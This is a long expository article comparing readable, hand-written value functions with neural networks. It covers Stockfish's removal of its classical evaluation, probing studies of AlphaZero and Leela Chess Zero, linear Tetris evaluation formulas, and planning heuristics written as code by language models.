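| Network on against network off, August 2020 | 20 seconds, eight threads | 89.5 | Search fitted to the old evaluation |
| Stockfish 12 against 11 | 5 seconds, three sets of openings | 174 to 217 | Search changes |
| Stockfish 15 against 11 | 5 seconds, three sets of openings | 348 to 419 | Search changes, newer networks |
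| Network against hand-crafted evaluation, documentation | Not given | about 250 | Search fitted to the network, old evaluation frozen |

The networks improved between 2020 and 2023, which accounts for part of the rise from 90 to 250. The search also changed. Engines save time by discarding moves that look unpromising, and a more accurate evaluation makes it safer to discard more. To reach a nominal depth of 30 from the starting position, the last version before the network examined 40.6 million positions, Stockfish 12 examined 41.4 million, and Stockfish 17 examined 6.3 million.

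A search that discards so much may work poorly with the hand-crafted evaluation. In *Stockfish classical going downhill now*, Uski (December 2020) reported a 6,440-game match in which the then-current engine, with its network switched off, lost by about 20 Elo to the last version from before the network. Another participant in the discussion blamed the more aggressive pruning. In a note quoted in *Stockfish no longer has contempt* (Birchfield, 2021), the developers called the version of 31 July 2020 "probably our strongest classical player ever" and recommended it to anyone who wanted the hand-crafted evaluation, because it was the last version with a search tuned for that evaluation.

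Reynolds (2020), in *Classical Stockfish*, argued that the handicap would not last, because most search improvements help whatever evaluation the engine uses. He expected the hand-crafted mode to become stronger than its earlier version soon. Some evidence supports him. Krik tested Stockfish 16 without its network and, in the 2023 forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, estimated that it was 30 to 40 Elo stronger in blitz than the July 2020 version. This is one user's estimate, but it suggests that the mismatched search explains only a modest part of the 250 points.

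Stockfish's maintainers said the hand-crafted evaluation had stayed "in frozen form" since the network arrived, although developers were still testing changes to it in late 2020 with the network switched off. Nobody knows how strong it would have become with three more years of tuning and a search designed for it. The four releases from Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 11 gained between 207 and 242 Elo in total, from search and evaluation together, so continued work might have closed some of the gap with the network.

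The two headline figures are biased in opposite directions. The 90-point figure from August 2020 probably understates what the network could do, because it was one of the first networks and ran with a search that developers had spent years tuning to the hand-crafted evaluation. The 250-point figure is biased upward because it compares a mature network, in an engine built around it, with a hand-crafted evaluation that no one was improving any more.

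The difference a neural network makes hardly matters against human players. In 2014 Stockfish 5, which used only hand-crafted evaluation, played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world. It won 1½–½ over the two games in which he had help from an older engine, and by the same score over the two in which it started a pawn down. Later versions gained hundreds of rating points before Stockfish adopted a neural network. Stockfish's FAQ describes the gap between the engine and human players today as almost impossible to measure, since a person would first have to score at least a handful of wins and draws.

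### Removing the old code

Stockfish still used its hand-crafted evaluation in some positions for three years. In August 2020 the developers introduced a hybrid that used the network when material was fairly even and the old evaluation otherwise, because a rough but fast evaluation is good enough when one side is a rook ahead. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived page of the Chessprogramming wiki, this could make the engine up to 10 per cent faster and gained about 20 Elo.

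By 2023 that advantage had nearly disappeared. The developers deleted the old evaluation on 11 July, according to the forum thread that Soszynski opened that week, although the project's documentation gives August. According to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they removed it because it made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code, no longer mattered for strength, and had not led to new inputs for the network, as they had hoped it would. They thought it was still probably the best evaluation of its class. In three matches of 100,000 games each, the engine without it lost by 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 Elo. These matches measured only the loss of a shortcut in lopsided positions, so they don't show how the two evaluations compare elsewhere.

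Stockfish's developers still wanted a quick, rough evaluation after they removed the hand-crafted one. In September 2023 they had added a function that only counted material, which is about as readable as a value function can be. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the hand-crafted evaluation, had a small second network for positions that are easy to decide. The developers then removed the material count as unnecessary, in a commit quoted by Blass (2024) in *misleading comments about simple evaluation in stockfish*. Stockfish 19 has dropped the small network too, because it underperformed in some positions.

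### The case for keeping it

The most persistent critic in Soszynski's thread was a programmer who posts as amchess and develops ShashChess, an engine based on Stockfish. He argued that the old evaluation, though weaker than the network, was already better than any human and had about a dozen terms that correspond to chapters in strategy books. Players could compare its scores with the network's and learn from the difference, which he said many grandmasters he knew found very useful. An engine could also imitate a weaker player by switching terms off, whereas he said Stockfish's own handicap mode just makes random mistakes more often. Another user complained that networks make engines stronger but remove their style.

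Althoff asked whether, for teaching, one could instead train a network on games by players of the desired strength. A project called Maia does this, amchess agreed, though he thought it took much more time. Such a network might play like a club player, but it would not give the student a table of named terms.

syzygy, a contributor to Stockfish, replied that the old evaluation was a lot of code to maintain and that earlier versions remained available to anyone who wanted them. Standard Stockfish had never let users adjust its individual weights, so people who wanted to do that already needed a modified version. He had also never thought of the hand-crafted evaluation as playing like a human, and if the network broke old strategic principles, students could start rewriting the textbooks. He called the removal a judgement call by the maintainers and found it hard to justify spending test games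 on code that did not make Stockfish stronger. ShashChess kept the old evaluation for its handicap mode.

The practical part of this reply is strong, because the evaluation had stopped changing and an old copy of Stockfish prints much the same table of terms as a new one would have. The critics' wider complaint was about the project's aim, and on that the two sides did not really disagree about the facts. amchess wanted a tool for improving players, while syzygy said openly that the point of improving Stockfish was to improve Stockfish.

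Developers normally have to show that removing code does no harm, and a user in *About removal of classical evaluation* objected that this change would have failed the usual test. He was probably right, since all three matches showed a loss too consistent to be chance. Another participant answered that the small second network already did the same job and was worth more Elo.

### Named inputs return

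Two years after the maintainers gave up on getting new inputs from the old code, Stockfish adopted "threat inputs" following work on the engines Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess (sscg13, 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*). Each input represents a pair of pieces in which the first attacks the square the second occupies. The hand-crafted evaluation also had a term for threats.

In the tests, greater accuracy again helped more when the engine had more time. The new network's calculated lead over the old one was about 2 Elo in ten-second games, 4 in one-minute games and 7 in much longer ones. These figures are probably a little high, because the tests stopped as soon as the network had passed. The gain also depended on hardware, and the developers estimated it at 14 Elo in one-minute games on ARM processors. Stockfish 18, the 2026 release with these inputs, beat Stockfish 17 by up to 46 Elo.

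The developers have continued to adjust the list of inputs. In February 2026 sscg13 removed the inputs for attacks on a king, which saved 13 megabytes. In April anematode (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, added inputs for a pawn blocked by another pawn directly in front of it. Stockfish 19, released in September, added pawn-pair inputs and gained up to 44 Elo on its predecessor. The developers still trade speed for accuracy. A network from August 2026 was slightly slower than the one before, but tony (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*, reports that its better evaluation outweighed the lost speed in very long games.

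The output has also become easier to interpret in one respect. A score of 1.00 used to mean an advantage of one pawn. The network's evaluation follows material much less closely, so the developers rescaled it, and 1.00 now means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong copy of Stockfish in one-minute games.

Anyone can check an input, such as whether a white bishop on b5 attacks a black knight on c6, but the computation from the inputs to that score is no easier to follow than it was in 2020. The old evaluation gave a safe pawn's attack on a piece a fixed weight, which a player could argue was too high. In the network, the bishop's attack activates a list of learned numbers that the later layers combine with all the others, so the attack has no fixed value and may raise White's score in one position and lower it in another.

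## How much of a strong chess network's judgement can named concepts reproduce?

Stockfish's hand-crafted evaluation may have lost to neural networks because it lacked terms for some important features of a position, or because it combined the right terms badly. Match results can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers have therefore examined the internals of strong networks to find out which named concepts they contain and whether those concepts are enough to predict the networks' evaluations.

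The best-studied case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. For each position, its network returns a probability for every move (the policy) and a value v from −1 (an expected loss) to 1 (an expected win). A tree search uses both to choose a move. Nobody gave the network a term for king safety or mobility, so any such concept inside it must come from training.

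### Reading concepts from AlphaZero's layers

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for human concepts. They took 93 scores from Stockfish 8's hand-crafted evaluation, covering terms such as threats and space for each side and phase of the game. They also programmed 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and whether a side can capture the enemy queen.

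The network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations. For each concept c and each layer, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the layer's activations z that tries to reproduce the concept:

$$\hat{c} = w^{\top}z + b, \qquad r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-\hat{c})^2}{\sum (c-\bar{c})^2}$$

Most probes were trained on 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty for relying on many activations, and tested on 30,000 others. An r² of 1 means the probe reproduces the concept perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average c̄. All these concepts can be worked out from the board, so the probe tests whether the network has put that information into a form that a simple sum can pick out.

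A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. McGrath and his colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw board input and on an untrained network. They also tested whether probes could predict random numbers, and none could. Probes for many concepts scored low on the raw input and the untrained network, but their scores rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

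In a longer version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the probe for Stockfish's total score reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. For most concepts, the probes became more accurate up to about that depth, then levelled off or declined, so the second half of the network either selects moves or computes things not on the list of concepts. The probes could hardly detect a few pawn concepts at any depth. They also predicted the general threats score poorly, although they predicted specific threats, such as the capture of a queen, well. AlphaZero may weigh threats differently from Stockfish, or the penalty may have made the probes miss information spread over many activations.

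In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search plays exchanges out before it evaluates, but AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of one, so its network has to account for the recapture. Some of what the network computes therefore substitutes for search, and Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need it.

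### Predicting the value from the concepts

The figure of 0.75 describes how well AlphaZero's activations predict Stockfish's score. To learn how much of AlphaZero's judgement the concepts reproduce, one has to predict in the other direction. McGrath and colleagues did this with a weighted sum of concepts, which the function tanh squeezes into the range from −1 to 1:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w^{\top}c + b)$$

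They chose the weights that minimised the average absolute gap between this estimate and v over 100,000 positions, and repeated the fit for networks saved at different stages of training. When the only concepts were differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the piece values in beginners' books after 128,000 training steps.

They then used six Stockfish terms, scaled so that their weights were comparable. The weights for material and space were the first to differ reliably from zero, after 2,000 steps, though the weight for space stayed fairly low. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but became substantial only from 32,000. Imbalance, Stockfish's correction for combinations of pieces, ended with a weight of about zero.

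Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, described a similar order before he saw these results. He compared games between successive versions of the network. In his view, it judged material well at 32,000 steps but not at 16,000, and the main improvement by 64,000 was in judging king safety. This agreement makes it more likely that the weights reflect real features of AlphaZero's play.

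McGrath and his colleagues tested the formula on 30,000 further positions, but they discuss its weights and not how closely it matched v. A term can have a large weight in a formula that fits badly, so the weights do not show how much of AlphaZero's judgement the six terms reproduce. The formula also left out passed pawns, the separate terms for each kind of piece and all 116 custom concepts, so even a poor fit would not have shown that the full vocabulary could not reproduce that judgement well.

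### Why readable concepts may not explain the value

A network can contain a concept in perfectly readable form while its value is nothing like a weighted sum of such concepts. Suppose White has one bishop and Black's pawns are fixed on squares of one colour. A bishop only ever reaches squares of its own colour, so it can attack the pawns only if the colours match. Imagine a network that gives White 0.2 for a match and −0.2 otherwise:

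| White's bishop | Black's pawns | Network's value |
|---|---|---|
| Light squares | Light squares | 0.2 |
| Light squares | Dark squares | −0.2 |
| Dark squares | Light squares | −0.2 |
| Dark squares | Dark squares | 0.2 |

Probes could read both colours from this network without error, and the value depends on nothing else. But if the four cases are equally common, the best weighted sum of the two colours gives each a weight of zero and predicts 0 every time, so it explains none of the variation in the value. A designer could fix this by adding a third feature that records whether the colours match.

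AlphaZero shows a milder version of the same mismatch. Probes could read imbalance from its early layers, but the term had almost no weight in the value. Stockfish's material score became harder to read in the later layers of well-trained networks, although material was a strong predictor of the value. *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta* (Pálsson, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining game-playing programs, found that how well probes detect a concept correlates only moderately with how important the concept is. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared an engine's neural network evaluations with those of its hand-crafted counterpart and identified some of the main differences.

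Tests that change one feature at a time have a related limit, because they show that a network responds to each feature but not how its response changes when several features occur together. *DeepChess* (2017), for example, describes an early neural evaluator that responded correctly to pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a feature such as a passed pawn and one without. It argues that such an evaluator has more potential than a linear sum of features.

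McGrath and colleagues caution that their probes measure correlation. A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, and editing the board does not always show which of the two it detects, because one edit can change two concepts at once. If a queen shields its king from a rook, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

### Changing a concept inside the network

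Another option is to alter the activations directly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) did this with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. It worked out which move the network would output after each of its 15 layers if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the output at a middle layer was the winning move, but the final output was a different one.

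To find out why, they used Stockfish 8's terms again. For each term, they calculated how much every legal move changes it and averaged the changes, weighting each move by the probability a layer gives it. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The rejected solutions were often sacrifices.

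The researchers then shifted the activations near the end of the network so that its moves would do less to reduce the opponent's threats. The share of 10,000 puzzles solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. At the most effective strength, the network solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. In a separate set of 8,648 puzzles where the network had dropped the right answer, the same shift recovered that answer in 71.7 per cent. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

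This is better evidence than a probe can give, because changing something tied to a named term changed the moves. But it concerns the policy, and the excessive caution was not a fault in the value function, since the network's value output already rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also warn that Stockfish's terms are stand-ins and that the network probably has features that do not correspond closely to them.

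The terms are still useful for commentary, because mentioning the right ideas is easier than reproducing the evaluation. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) uses 200,000 positions to extract directions for Stockfish 8's concepts from the last shared layer of another Leela network. It then passes the most relevant concepts to a language model that writes commentary.

### Shuffling the starting position

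Chess960 shuffles the starting order of the back-rank pieces, so memorised openings are useless. A hand-written rule for knight outposts would still identify them. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether concepts read from a network can also be identified in Chess960. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search but is much worse at Chess960. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts.

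With the most accurate of three probing methods, probes trained on standard chess identified the concepts with 77 to 86 per cent accuracy in standard positions and 71 to 77 per cent in Chess960 positions. Accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knight outposts and from 77.2 to 72.9 per cent for centre control. The abstract gives the loss as 10 to 20 per cent, but the full results show losses of about 1 to 12 percentage points across all concepts and methods. Accuracy also fell with depth. It was 70 to 85 per cent in early layers and 50 to 65 per cent by the fifteenth of 18 layers, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

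Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers become "alien". The first conclusion fits the network's poor play in Chess960, but the probes may be partly responsible for the results. A probe trained on standard games can learn to detect the pawn formations that usually accompany outposts, and then fail when those formations are rare. The decline with depth is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a network can use a concept in its middle layers and keep only the result. AlphaZero's later layers may have discarded the imbalance score in this way.

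### Concepts without names

All these studies start from a list of concepts that people wrote, so they can't find concepts that are not on it. McGrath and his colleagues also split AlphaZero's activations into 36 recurring patterns per layer without using any labels. One pattern corresponded to the number of enemy pieces that could move to each square. The researchers could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

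Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for such unnamed knowledge. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines it had considered. They then looked for the sparsest direction v in the network's activations that satisfied

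$$v^{\top}z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top}z_t^{-}$$

at every step t, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from an inferior one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) A direction that passes represents something the chosen plan has more of throughout.

Many such directions are useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a direction only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that exemplify it to choose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same type. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the directions. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not reconstruct them consistently better than patterns from human games, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original directions.

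Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same types. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

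The experiment had no comparison group that studied other puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set may have been easier, or that the players may have just learned to look for strange moves, and they call the result a proof of concept. It still suggests that AlphaZero had learned things that the best human players had not fully mastered and could partly pick up from examples. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for planning concepts to Leela, whose network is public.

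The puzzles involve some familiar ideas. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but losing if it is not. Weakening a king's pawn cover and sacrificing material are both standard ideas, but Schut and her colleagues say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine known ones in ways that go against human principles, and a grandmaster called one such idea "not natural".

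### Missing concepts or missing combinations

To separate the two explanations, one could predict the network's value twice from the same list of concepts, first with a weighted sum and then with a flexible network that has no other input. The improvement from the first to the second would measure interactions between the concepts, and any remaining error would come from information missing from the list. McGrath and his colleagues ran only the first of these fits, so their study can't show how much of the loss comes from each cause.

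The answer would also depend on how detailed the list of concepts is. The inputs of Stockfish's network are nameable facts about where the pieces stand, and together they describe almost the whole position, so the network's advantage over a weighted sum of those facts comes from how it combines them. A list of a dozen strategic terms leaves out much more of the position, and no formula for combining the terms can recover the missing information.

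A vocabulary like Stockfish's probably loses strength both because it lacks some concepts and because it misses interactions between the concepts it has, with the interactions likely accounting for more of the loss. Probes find most of the familiar concepts inside AlphaZero, and the new ideas that people have described are mostly unusual combinations of old ones. The main reason for doubt is the unexplained patterns in AlphaZero's later layers, which could be combinations too complex to recognise or something else.

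The distinction matters less to someone who wants to repair a readable evaluation, because they can add any interaction as a new named term. As with quadratic rules, the difficulty is the number of candidates. The 209 concepts in the AlphaZero study form 21,736 pairs, and the queen sacrifice that depends on a pawn on h6 involves more than two concepts.

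## Where have readable value functions matched or beaten neural networks?

In chess, a hand-written sum of terms plays worse than neural networks, but in Tetris a sum of nine features still plays about as well as they do, at least on a small grid that researchers often use. More recently, language models have written value functions as ordinary code for planning programs, which work out sequences of actions. In one large test, this code solved slightly more problems than the leading machine-learned alternative.

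### Six features for Tetris

In Tetris, four-cell pieces fall one at a time onto a grid 10 cells wide and normally 20 high. A full row disappears, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. Most research versions give one point per cleared row, so the value of a position is the average number of further rows the program would clear from it. To choose a move, the program tries every rotation and column for the current piece, scores each resulting grid and picks the placement with the highest score.

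Until 2008 the best artificial player used a formula by Pierre Dellacherie, a self-declared average player. Algorta and Şimşek (2017), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, report that he picked six features and tuned their weights by trial and error:

$$V = -4H - W - R - C - L + E$$

H is the number of holes, which are empty cells with a filled cell above them in the same column. W measures wells, which are open shafts one cell wide with filled cells or walls on both sides. A well of depth d adds 1 + 2 + … + d to W. R and C are the row and column transitions, which count the changes between filled and empty cells along every row and column respectively, with the walls and floor treated as filled. L is the landing height of the piece, measured at its middle. E, the eroded cells, is the number of rows the piece clears times the number of its own cells in those rows.

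Suppose two flat bars cover columns 1 to 8 of the bottom row, the rest of the grid is empty, and the next piece is an S. The program could stand it upright in columns 8 and 9, half on the bars and half on the floor, which leaves a well two cells deep in column 10. It could also lay the piece flat on the bars in columns 1 to 3, which leaves an empty cell under the overhanging end.

| Feature | Weight | Upright | Flat |
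|---|---|---|---|
| Holes | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| Wells | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Row transitions | −1 | 44 | 42 |
| Column transitions | −1 | 10 | 12 |
| Landing height | −1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Eroded cells | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | −59 | −61.5 |

The upright placement scores 2.5 points higher. The hole lowers the flat placement's score by 4 points directly and by another 2 through column transitions, which is more than the upright placement's penalties for its deeper well and rougher rows. The 17 empty rows each add two row transitions, one at each wall, so these 34 transitions don't affect the choice.

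### From 30 lines to 51 million

Later programs kept the weighted sum and changed the features and the way of setting the weights.

| Year | Features | How the weights were set | Average lines cleared | Grid and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Holes and highest column | Value iteration | 30 | 16 rows high |
| 1996 | 21, including the height of every column | Policy iteration | 2,800 | Effectively 19 rows high |
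| 2003 | Dellacherie's six | By hand | 660,000 | 20 rows, strict end-of-game rule |
| 2006 | The same 21 | Direct search | 350,000 | 20 rows |
| 2009 | Dellacherie's six and three more | Direct search | 35 million | 20 rows |
| 2013 | The same nine | Classification of placements | 51 million | 20 rows |

With the 21 features, reinforcement learning methods cleared between 2,800 and about 14,000 lines. Szita and Lőrincz raised the count to 350,000 in 2006 without changing the features. Their method played games with many random sets of weights, kept the best-scoring sets and drew new ones near them. Better features helped too. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*, Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer ran this kind of search on a grid only 10 rows high. It cleared about 500 lines with the 21 features and 3,000 with the nine.

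Their own method produced the record of 51 million. It plays short simulated games from many positions to find which placements work best, then adjusts the weights until the formula picks those placements.

Small differences in the rules make these scores hard to compare. Dellacherie's 660,000 lines come from a version that ends the game when a new piece has no room to appear in the centre of the top row. Many research versions continue until every placement would overflow the grid, and under more lenient rules his formula clears about 5 million lines. The improvement since then is therefore roughly tenfold, rather than the 77-fold difference between the scores in the table.

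Grid size matters even more. The controller that clears 51 million lines on the standard grid clears only 4,300 on the 10-row grid. Another set of weights, tuned on the 10-row grid, clears 5,000 lines on that grid and 29 million on the standard one. Seeing the next piece also helps a great deal, and a linear formula with that information cleared 480 million lines in 2005.

### What the tuned weights mean

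In 2009, Boumaza used an evolutionary search to tune weights for Tetris and got values close to Dellacherie's. The search used no information about what the features meant, so this agreement suggests that Dellacherie had judged their importance well.

The 51-million-line controller is harder to interpret, because it gives holes a weight of +2.03 even though it strongly penalizes them overall. A hole also affects three other features, with weights of −9.48 for each row that contains a hole, −6.32 for each column transition and −0.43 for each filled cell above a hole. Suppose a new hole has one filled cell above it and lies in a row without other holes. Compared with the same grid with the hole filled, the score changes by 2.03 − 9.48 − 2 × 6.32 − 0.43 = −20.52, before any change in the row transitions. The positive weight only corrects for the overlap between features.

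The scores are also poor estimates of how many lines the program will clear. Boumaza (2013), in *How to design good Tetris players*, points out that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision, since only the ranking of the placements matters. A score of −59 therefore has no meaning on its own, though the readable formula ranks placements well. When Gabillon and his colleagues instead fitted a weighted sum of the same nine features to the expected future score, the program cleared only 400 lines on the small grid, compared with an average of 4,300 for their own method. They concluded that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than the corresponding value functions.

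### Neural networks in Tetris

Algorta and Şimşek report that early deep networks that learned from the raw grid cleared at most a couple of hundred lines. The stronger networks start from hand-designed features. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) list records for the 10-row grid, where a network that takes column heights and holes as input averages 4,900 lines. This is practically level with the best linear formula, which clears 5,000. Chen, Xiong and colleagues' own network, which uses the nine features of the record controller, averages 3,829 after only three minutes of training.

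The features differ, however. A weighted sum of column heights and holes clears about 500 lines on this grid, and a network with the same kind of input clears almost ten times as many. The network seems to make up for weak features by combining them, and Dellacherie's features seem to contain the useful combinations already. Giving a network these better features does not always help. An older network that used them cleared about 150,000 lines on the standard grid, far fewer than the tuned sums.

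*PACT* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play Tetris. The model chose among placements based on their consequences, such as rows cleared, holes, height and bumpiness, which the game engine calculated for the current piece and the visible next one. In training, it cleared 19,975 lines over roughly 50,000 pieces, close to the maximum of 20,000 for that many pieces. The model can therefore survive for a long time, but the record for a linear value function, 51 million lines, requires more than 2,000 times as many pieces.

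Networks keep a clear lead in a harder variant of Tetris that has only S and Z pieces. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote controllers for this variant as C programs. The controllers cleared between 180 and 223 lines on average, depending on the agents' instructions, while the best published network cleared 294.8. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because its score comes from the best of several trained versions and the programs had to finish each game within one second of computing time. Still, short programs have not matched it, perhaps because a few familiar features miss something that matters when every piece is awkward.

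### Why so few features are enough

*Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (2016) found that a program can usually choose well in the standard game without knowing a good evaluation function, because it can rule out most placements by comparing them with each other. A piece has a median of 17 possible placements. One placement dominates another if it is better on at least one feature and worse on none. Discarding the dominated placements reduces the median to 3 and requires knowing only the sign of each feature's weight.

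If the order of the weights from heaviest to lightest is also known, a placement can win whatever the exact weights are, as long as its advantages on the heavier features make up for its disadvantages on the lighter ones. With this stronger test, the median falls to 1. Neither placement of the S piece above dominates the other in the simple sense, so the choice between them depends on more than the signs.

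A program can play reasonably well after learning only the sign of each feature's weight. In *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019), a program tried placements in short simulated games and recorded whether the best ones had more or less of each of eight features. Once the evidence for a feature was statistically significant, the program gave that feature a weight of +1 or −1. It played well with these equal-sized weights early in learning. When it then refined the sizes of the weights, it soon played nearly as well as a version given the signs from the start.

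The method learns the sign of each feature separately, so holes would presumably get a negative sign, although they have a positive weight in the record formula. The separately learned sign is the more natural answer to whether a feature is good or bad.

### When four lines at once count for more

Many versions of Tetris give the most points for clearing four rows together, which requires dropping a bar upright into a deep well. Dellacherie's formula penalises preparing for this, subtracting 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points for a well four cells deep. It adds the 4 × 4 = 16 points for eroded cells only when the bar arrives. The program looks at one piece at a time, so it could easily close the well before then.

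Changing the sign of the wells term would not solve the problem, because a well is useful only if the rows beside it are nearly full and the stack is low enough to wait for a bar. Algorta and Şimşek therefore doubt that a linear function is the best choice for this way of scoring, and suggest that programs could learn subgoals such as preparing a four-row clear. A designer could also combine conditions in one named feature, such as rows that lack only one cell in the same column. Algorta and Şimşek noted that programs in 2017 still played far worse than experts without time pressure, so linear formulas had not solved the game despite clearing millions of lines.

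### Planning heuristics as program code

A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as delivering every parcel. It guides the search with a heuristic h(s), an estimate of the cost of the actions still needed from state s. If each action's reward is minus its cost, −h(s) is a value function.

Planning problems come in domains, families of tasks with the same kinds of actions, such as restacking blocks in Blocksworld. Some heuristics work in any domain. FF, one of the best known, solves a simplified version of the task in which no action undoes anything, then adds up the costs of the actions in that solution. A heuristic for a single domain can be more accurate, but until recently an expert usually had to write it or a program had to learn it from solved tasks.

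In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write heuristics as Python functions. They gave each model a description of the domain, its smallest and largest training tasks, sample heuristics for two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They requested 25 functions per domain and ran each one in a planner on the training tasks, with five minutes per task. They kept the function that solved the most tasks and used speed to break ties. This selection tests only performance, much as Fishtest does for chess. The planner follows the lowest estimate at each step and applies the actual rules of the domain, so a bad heuristic can slow it down but can't produce an invalid plan.

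They then tested the selected functions on 720 new tasks from eight domains. Many were much larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks in Blocksworld, compared with 29 in training. DeepSeek R1 produced the best functions. The table compares them with the strongest hand-made heuristic in the test and with heuristics learned separately for each domain. The hand-made heuristic works in any domain and adds up a separate cost estimate for each part of the goal.

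| Domain (90 tasks each) | Hand-made | Learned | Written by DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 44 | 72 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Floortile | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 33 | 37 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 38 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 73 | 70 |
| Transport | 51 | 28 | 59 |
| Total | 324 | 371 | 373 |

The generated functions nearly tied with the learned heuristic overall, but results differed widely between domains, and without Transport the learned heuristic would be well ahead. But the generated functions ran in a slow Python planner, while the other two methods ran in a fast C++ one. FF solved 295 tasks in the C++ planner and only 243 in the Python one, so the generated functions would probably solve more tasks in a faster planner.

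The learned heuristic uses classical machine learning rather than a neural network. Corrêa and his colleagues consider it the state of the art among learned planning heuristics, so code that matches it is probably competitive with neural heuristics too, but they did not test a neural heuristic directly.

Other tests of generated code had mixed results. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) had language models write heuristics in the programming language Rust for tasks involving numbers such as fuel or money. A portfolio of GPT-4.1's heuristics solved 247 of 360 tasks, while the best single conventional planner solved 217. A portfolio of conventional heuristics solved 295, although its designers had chosen its members by their results on the same tasks. GPT-4.1's heuristics solved all 20 tasks in one sailing domain, where the best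 single conventional planner solved 1, but only 4 of 20 in a planetary rover domain.

### Reading the generated code

Some of this code is as easy to follow as Dellacherie's formula. DeepSeek R1's function for Blocksworld checks each block named in the goal. If the block is in the wrong place, the function adds 1, plus 2 for every block on top of it. A misplaced block under two others therefore adds 5. A reader can also see a flaw in the function, which counts a block once for each misplaced block beneath it.

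The models also had to write a comment explaining each calculation. The comments help the reader, but they don't affect the planner, so a wrong explanation would not lower the test score. Anyone who wants to know what the function computes still has to read the code.

Code becomes harder to read when a program repeatedly rewrites it to improve its score. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) used language models to evolve C++ heuristics that work in any domain. In each of 320 rounds, a model rewrote an existing heuristic, and the system compiled the new version and tested it on up to 100 training tasks. The system sorted the heuristics into types by their speed and how well they guided the search, and kept the best of each type to rewrite in later rounds.

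On 720 new tasks, the best evolved heuristic solved 368 and the strongest of 19 established heuristics solved 352. The evolved heuristic starts from the same simplified plan as FF. It adds a penalty for a conflict if several actions in that plan change the same variable, and another for each goal not yet reached. Gestrin and Seipp consider this heuristic interpretable. They also point out that its conflict count includes cases where two actions set a variable to the same value, which are not conflicts. The program does not check for these cases because doing so would take time, but a careful reader can see from the code that they are counted.

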